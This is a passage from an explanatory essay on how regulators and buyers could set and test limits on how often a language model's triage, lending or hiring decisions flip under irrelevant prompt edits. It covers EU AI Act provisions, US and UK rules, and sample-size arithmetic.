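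The high-risk rules were due to start applying in August 2026. The European Parliament and Council postponed them in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and 2 August 2028 for Annex I products, partly because the technical standards were late. The Commission can also relax the requirements for products whose own safety law gives at least equal protection. It has until August 2027 to specify where it will do so, so medical device makers don't yet know exactly which rules they will face.

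Systems already on the market when the rules start are exempt until their makers significantly change the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless, but a private clinic could keep using an exempt system indefinitely. Replacing a system's language model might count as a significant change and bring the whole system under the rules. This could give makers a reason to keep an old model, even though newer ones are mostly less sensitive to changes in prompt wording.

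### Articles 9 and 15

*Article 9* of the Act, in the European Commission's online edition, requires a system's maker to identify the foreseeable risks, reduce them and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Before selling the system, the maker must test it against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit its purpose, and the tests must ensure that the system performs consistently.

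The maker of a triage system probably could not meet this requirement without testing typing errors and anxious wording, since patients will certainly send messages that contain both. But Article 9 does not mention matched pairs, so a maker could argue that an ordinary accuracy test on real messages is enough because they already include typing errors.

*Article 15*, also in the European Commission's edition, requires an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness. Systems must be as resilient as possible to errors and inconsistencies, particularly those arising from interaction with people, a description that fits bad spelling and hesitant wording fairly well. A separate paragraph on deliberate attempts by outsiders to manipulate a system is more relevant to the fabricated legal authority that changed GPT-5.2's lists of statutes.

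Article 15 requires makers to declare a system's accuracy in its instructions, but not its flip rate. In the earlier example of 1,000 messages, a maker could truthfully declare 90% accuracy even though an irrelevant edit changed 12% of the decisions. *Recital 74*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, refers more broadly to "performance metrics", but recitals explain a law and create no duties of their own. A hospital that wants to know the flip rate should therefore ask for it in the contract.

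### The missing robustness standard

A technical standard could turn "appropriate" robustness into a specific test. The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists robustness among the subjects on which it has requested standards from CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies. Once the EU lists a requested standard in its Official Journal, it is a harmonised standard, and regulators presume that a system whose maker follows it meets the corresponding legal requirement.

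The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. CEN and CENELEC (2025) then adopted what they called an exceptional and temporary measure, intended to have the standards ready by the last quarter of 2026. Only one standard, on quality management, had appeared by 21 October 2026, when the European Parliament's research service updated its briefing *AI Act* (2025).

Robustness is further behind than most of the other subjects. The draft in CEN and CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) went to national bodies for comment in May. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a July data sheet from Luxembourg, lists European drafts on bias and cybersecurity but none on robustness. In *AI trustworthiness framework*, Germany's standards body, DIN, gives 4 August 2026 as the start of its robustness project. An earlier DIN entry shows that the original plan was a single document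 on accuracy and robustness, so splitting them may have caused part of the delay.

The finished standard may still not contain a number that a clinic or bank can use. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* describes the companion standard on accuracy as "not specific to any particular sector", and a single limit is unlikely to suit emergency triage, consumer loans and court research. *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (Bisconti and Galisai, 2026) lists stochastic (partly random) behaviour among the reasons the technology is hard to standardise. A limit on how often a language model's answers flip would mean little unless the standard also fixed the number of repeats and the randomness setting.

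### The US and the UK

American and British rules mostly regulate the decision or the organisation that makes it, and say little about how to test a language model.

| Rules | Do they ask for tests of irrelevant changes? | Do they give a number? |
|---|---|---|
| US guidance on medical devices and decision support | not specifically | no general limit |
| US Equal Credit Opportunity Act | no, but it forbids decisions based on race, sex and other protected attributes | no |
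| US federal guidelines on hiring tests (1978) | no, they compare groups' selection rates | four-fifths, as a rule of thumb |
| New York City's law on automated hiring tools | no, it requires a yearly audit of selection rates | no pass mark |
| US guidance on banks' model risk (2011) | in general terms, through small changes to inputs | no |
| UK Equality Act 2010 | no, but it forbids discrimination | no |

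Under US law, software that advises a health professional can be exempt from regulation as a medical device if the professional can independently review the basis for each recommendation. Software that advises patients directly can't use this exemption. The reasoning is that a professional who sees the grounds for a recommendation can catch a bad one. This safeguard works less well when an irrelevant change to the prompt flips the answer, because the professional sees only one of the two answers.

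In lending, a matched pair that differs only in race comes close to testing the legal question of whether the lender would have approved the same applicant had they been White. A presidential order in April 2025 told federal agencies to give low priority to claims about a policy's unequal effects on groups, but the ban on treating an individual applicant worse because of race does not depend on such claims.

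US banking regulators described something like a flip test in SR 11-7, their 2011 guidance on model risk. They told banks to check how small changes in inputs affect a model's outputs, and warned that unexpectedly large changes can indicate an unstable model. This is easy to do with a statistical model, where a bank can raise an applicant's income by $100 and see how the output changes. Edits to a language model's prompt can't be measured on a scale like this. Adding the word "not" barely changes the text but completely changes its meaning, so a bank would first have to decide which edits count as small.

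Under Britain's Equality Act 2010, a lender can't justify direct racial discrimination, but it can defend a practice that indirectly disadvantages one ethnic group if the practice is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. A lender whose model reacted to an applicant's stated race would therefore have no defence, while one whose model reacted to poor spelling might have one, even if both models refused the same people. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 also lets people contest significant, fully automated decisions and obtain human intervention, but this helps only those who suspect that something went wrong.

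### Staged review in Utah

Regulators can also limit harm without testing for sensitivity. A state-approved pilot that began in Utah on 5 October 2026 lets an AI system from Nolla Health issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. The system can choose only from a short list of topical treatments, according to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, October 2026). A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions afterwards for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample.

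A physician can catch a bad prescription this way whatever its cause, even if the cause is a stable error that a flip test misses. But the physician reads only one version of each request. Two patients with the same skin condition could receive different treatments because they worded their requests differently, and both prescriptions might look reasonable. The state could check for this fairly cheaply by resubmitting some of the reviewed requests with irrelevant edits.

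### From harm to a threshold

A clinic that has to choose its own limit could start from the harm it expects:

expected harm = number of decisions × excess flips in the harmful direction × harm per flip

The number of decisions here should include only messages that have the feature. Suppose a clinic receives 50,000 messages a year, of which 12,500 sound anxious. Suppose also that the model wrongly keeps an extra 1% of these patients at home because of their tone, and that 2% of those kept home by this error suffer a serious injury. The expected harm is 12,500 × 0.01 × 0.02, or 2.5 serious injuries a year. If the clinic would accept at most one, the limit for these extra errors is 1 ÷ (12,500 × 0.02), or 0.4% of anxious messages.

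The same calculation is needed for the clinic's nurses, with whom the system is being compared. If an anxious tone misleads them in 0.6% of cases, it causes 1.5 serious injuries a year, one fewer than with the system. But tone is only one source of error. Suppose the nurses wrongly keep 3% of all 50,000 patients at home and the system 2%, including the errors that tone causes. The system would then make 500 fewer such errors and prevent about 10 serious injuries a year, although it is more sensitive to tone than the nurses.

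So if a clinic has already measured total errors on a realistic mix of messages, a limit on flips adds little to its estimate of total harm. The limit is more useful when the mix may change, or when correct answers are too expensive to establish for every case. Measuring flips also shows which patients the errors fall on, which is the main concern for protected attributes and can't be seen in an average.

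### Four kinds of limit

The simplest rule is a fixed ceiling, such as harmful flips in no more than 1% of matched pairs. Anyone can check it without first measuring how often nurses make the same error. But 1% means 125 patients a year at the clinic in the example and 50,000 at a national service that receives 5 million anxious messages. A fixed ceiling would also exclude a system with a 1.5% rate from a place where the existing staff's rate is 3%.

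A regulator could instead require that a system be no worse than professionals by more than a stated margin. Drug trials often use this design, called non-inferiority. If the system and the professionals both make harmful flips in a share p of cases, and the margin is m, the number of pairs needed for each is about:

n = 2p(1 − p) × (1.645 + 0.842)² ÷ m²

The two constants set a 5% risk of passing a system that is worse by the full margin and an 80% chance of passing one that is as good as the professionals. With p at 4%, a margin of 2 points requires about 1,200 pairs for each side, and a margin of 1 point requires about 4,700. Collecting that much data from professionals is expensive, especially because different people have to read the two versions of each case.

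The margin can also add up over successive systems. If the first system may be 1 point worse than the nurses, and each later system 1 point worse than the one before it, the third could be 3 points worse than the nurses. Each new system should therefore be compared with the nurses.

Protected attributes call for a stricter limit, since a lender can't offset discrimination against some applicants with better service for others. No finite test can show that a rate is exactly zero, so a regulator would have to choose a very low figure instead, such as 0.1%, and require makers to show that the true rate is below it. The tests would also need a control, such as replacing one White name with another. The limit should apply to individual flips as well as to the average effect, because otherwise a model that favours Black applicants in one type of case and White applicants in another could pass.

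Finally, the limit could vary with severity, so that each kind of flip is allowed to cause the same expected harm. The weights in this table are invented.

| Harmful flip | Relative harm | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| unnecessary visit | 1 | 10% |
| needed routine visit delayed | 10 | 1% |
| missed emergency | 100 | 0.1% |

This rule follows most directly from the harm calculation, and it requires people to state their assumptions. Someone who thinks a missed emergency is 1,000 times as bad as an unnecessary visit will want a limit of 0.01% for emergencies. Evidence about flips can't settle whether that weight is right. The weights should also reflect how much an unnecessary visit burdens the patients concerned.

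### How many pairs a test needs

A low limit is useful only if a test can show that a system meets it. If a system makes harmful flips in a share p of pairs, the chance of seeing none in n independent pairs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 ÷ n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. A test with no harmful flips in 300 pairs therefore shows a rate below about 1%, and showing a rate below 0.1% takes about 3,000 pairs. Each harmful flip observed raises the number of pairs needed.

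| Harmful flips in the test | Pairs needed to show a rate below 1% | Pairs needed to show a rate below 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 3,000 |
| 1 | 475 | 4,750 |
| 2 | 630 | 6,300 |
| 5 | 1,050 | 10,500 |

Good systems will often fail a small test that allows no harmful flips. A system with a true rate of 0.5%, half the 1% limit, has only a 22% chance of getting through 300 pairs without a harmful flip. It would have a better chance of passing a larger test that allows a few harmful flips.

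Repeat noise can also produce harmful flips. If a system wrongly switches to "stay at home" between two identical prompts 1% of the time, it will almost certainly show at least one harmful flip in 300 pairs, even if the edit has no effect. That is a good reason to fail the system if the limit is meant to protect patients from bad advice, whatever its cause. If the limit concerns a particular feature, the tester has to subtract the noise, which requires more pairs than the table shows.

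The pairs also have to come from different cases, and for the limit on missed emergencies, all 3,000 cases would have to be emergencies. The 52% figure for ChatGPT Health came from only four emergency vignettes.

Checking the edits may cost more than running the model on them. If three physicians each spend a minute on both versions of 3,000 pairs, the work takes 300 hours, or $60,000 at the triage benchmark's pay rate of $200 an hour. That is affordable for a company that sells to many hospitals but less so for a single clinic. Mechanical edits such as extra spaces hardly need a physician's check.

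The same arithmetic applies to the Utah pilot. If the physicians found no bad prescriptions among the first 100 patients, the true rate would probably be below 3%. If they still had found none after 500 patients, it would probably be below 0.6%. That may well be enough for acne creams, but it would not be for insulin.

### Why a four-fifths comparison can miss flips

The only numerical threshold in the US and UK rules is four-fifths. Under the 1978 guidelines, US federal agencies generally treat it as evidence of adverse impact if one group's selection rate is below 80% of the rate for the most-selected group. If an employer tested a hiring model on 1,000 matched pairs of applications that differ only in the name, the four-fifths rule would compare the groups' overall selection rates, not count the pairs in which the name changed the decision.

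| | Interview with White name | Rejection with White name |
|---|---|---|
| Interview with Black name | 495 | 45 |
| Rejection with Black name | 105 | 355 |

The model selects 60% of candidates with White names and 54% with Black names, a ratio of 0.90, so it passes comfortably. But its decision changed in 150 pairs. In 105 of them the candidate got an interview only under the White name, and in the other 45 only under the Black name. If the changes had been split evenly, the ratio would have been 1, however many decisions had changed.

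Llama-3.1-8B's hiring results, with answers that differed in 15% of pairs and a gap of 3 points, would pass this comparison if the model interviewed at least 15% of the favoured group. The rule does catch large effects that run in one direction. In the mortgage experiment the same model approved 45.3% of the applications from Hispanic tracts in New York and 66.0% of the White-tract versions, a ratio of 0.69. (The guidelines apply to employment, so this is only an illustration.)

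A ratio can also exaggerate a small difference. If a model selects 2.0% of one group and 1.5% of another, the ratio is 0.75, which fails the four-fifths test even though as few as 5 decisions in 1,000 may have changed. Under the guidelines, four-fifths is a rule of thumb, and smaller gaps can still count as evidence if they are statistically and practically significant. An employer therefore can't rely on passing the test, and should report how many decisions changed in each direction alongside the ratio.

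### Gaming the test

If a regulator publishes its test pairs, developers can train their models on them. A model might then ignore the published typing errors but still react to dialect. The regulator could publish the method and some example pairs, keep the rest of the pairs secret, and replace them after each round.

Makers can also repeat a test until their system passes. A system with a true harmful-flip rate of 1% has about a 5% chance of showing no harmful flips in 300 pairs. If its maker runs ten such tests with different pairs, the chance that at least one shows no harmful flips is about 40%. Article 9 requires makers to define their thresholds beforehand, which stops them from moving the limit after seeing the result. Another rule would be needed to stop them from discarding bad results, such as a requirement to register every test before running it.

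Another way to cheat is to choose easy cases, which produce few flips, so a regulator should choose the cases itself or require a random sample of real ones. It should also require the correct new answer in some minimum share, such as 90%, of the edits that should change the advice, so that a system can't pass by never changing its advice.

### After an update

A test result applies only to the version tested. The AI Act requires a new assessment after a substantial modification, unless the maker planned the change and the original assessment covered it. The US Food and Drug Administration similarly lets a device maker get advance approval for specified changes and the method of testing them. Both approaches suit planned updates, but they fit less well when a clinic's supplier builds on another company's language model and that company changes it without notice.

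Makers of high-risk systems must also keep collecting data after launch. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* notes that the 2026 changes kept the duty to have a monitoring system and plan but dropped the binding template. The Commission must publish guidance, with a voluntary template, by 2 September 2027. That guidance would be a good place to recommend matched pairs.

To detect in a full retest that an update has doubled the rate of harmful flips from 1% to 2%, a clinic needs about 1,800 pairs per version if it uses different pairs for each, or fewer if it runs the same pairs on both. It should keep a private set of pairs for retests and add new messages each time.

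Between updates, a clinic can run a small test in the background. Each week it copies 100 real messages that led to "come in", adds an irrelevant edit to each copy and counts how many now lead to "stay at home". Patients receive only the answer to their original message, and clinicians need to read only the pairs whose answers differ. If 1% of answers normally change, four or more will change by chance in about 2% of weeks, so an alarm set at four would give roughly one false alarm a year. If an update raises the rate to 5%, the alarm will go off in about three weeks out of four. It would usually miss a smaller rise, say to 2%, in any one week, so the clinic should also add up the results over several months.

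Checking whether flips affect one group more than others may require data about ethnicity or health, which EU law restricts. The 2026 regulation extends an existing exception so that organisations that use AI systems, as well as those that make them, can process such data when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Matched pairs with invented names avoid most of the problem because they don't use data about any real applicant's ethnicity.

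### Outcomes short of refusal

A system that exceeds its limit may still be usable in a narrower role. The choice depends on where the harmful flips occur.

| Test result | Possible response |
|---|---|
| harmful flips mostly involve one complaint, such as chest pain | send those messages straight to a nurse |
| the advice to stay at home is unreliable | have a nurse approve it every time |
| free text causes flips but a form does not | offer the form, and test what it leaves out |
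| too few pairs to judge | run a small pilot in which a clinician checks every answer |
| decisions change with a protected attribute | stop using the system for those decisions |

These responses reduce different parts of the expected harm. Utah's short list of treatments limits the harm a wrong prescription can do, while a nurse's approval reduces the number of flips that reach patients. But if the clinic tells 30,000 patients a year to stay at home and a nurse spends two minutes on each, approval takes 1,000 hours of nursing time a year.

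Restrictions can also hurt the people they are supposed to protect. If a system reacts badly to poor spelling, the clinic could send every badly spelled message to a nurse. But if nurses take a day longer to reply than the system does, patients with limited English would wait longer than everyone else. The clinic should therefore measure waiting times as well as flips after the change.

### The case against a single number

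A flip rate depends on the cases, the edits, the number of possible answers and the scoring method, so the same system could pass a 1% limit in one laboratory and fail it in another. An overall rate can also hide harm concentrated in one group. If harmful flips affect 10% of messages from patients with limited English and nobody else, and those patients send one message in 20, the overall rate is only 0.5%. No study has shown that patients start to come to harm at a particular flip rate, so a universal limit would imply more evidence than exists.

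The AI Act currently lets a company judge whether the risk of its own product is acceptable, and without a number, outsiders have little to hold it to. If a company promises a rate below 0.5%, anyone can check whether it has kept that promise, but if it promises "appropriate" robustness, it can always dispute what the word means.

A sensible compromise is for regulators to standardise the test and for makers to publish their limits, the harm calculation behind them and the results for each feature and group. Hospitals and banks could then apply stricter limits where their own staff do better. Regulators would set limits themselves only where the consequences are similar everywhere, as with missed emergencies and decisions that change with race. Even there, they should choose limits that makers can feasibly test. Testing a limit of 0.01% for missed emergencies would take about 30,000 independent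 emergency cases, and few makers could collect that many before launch.
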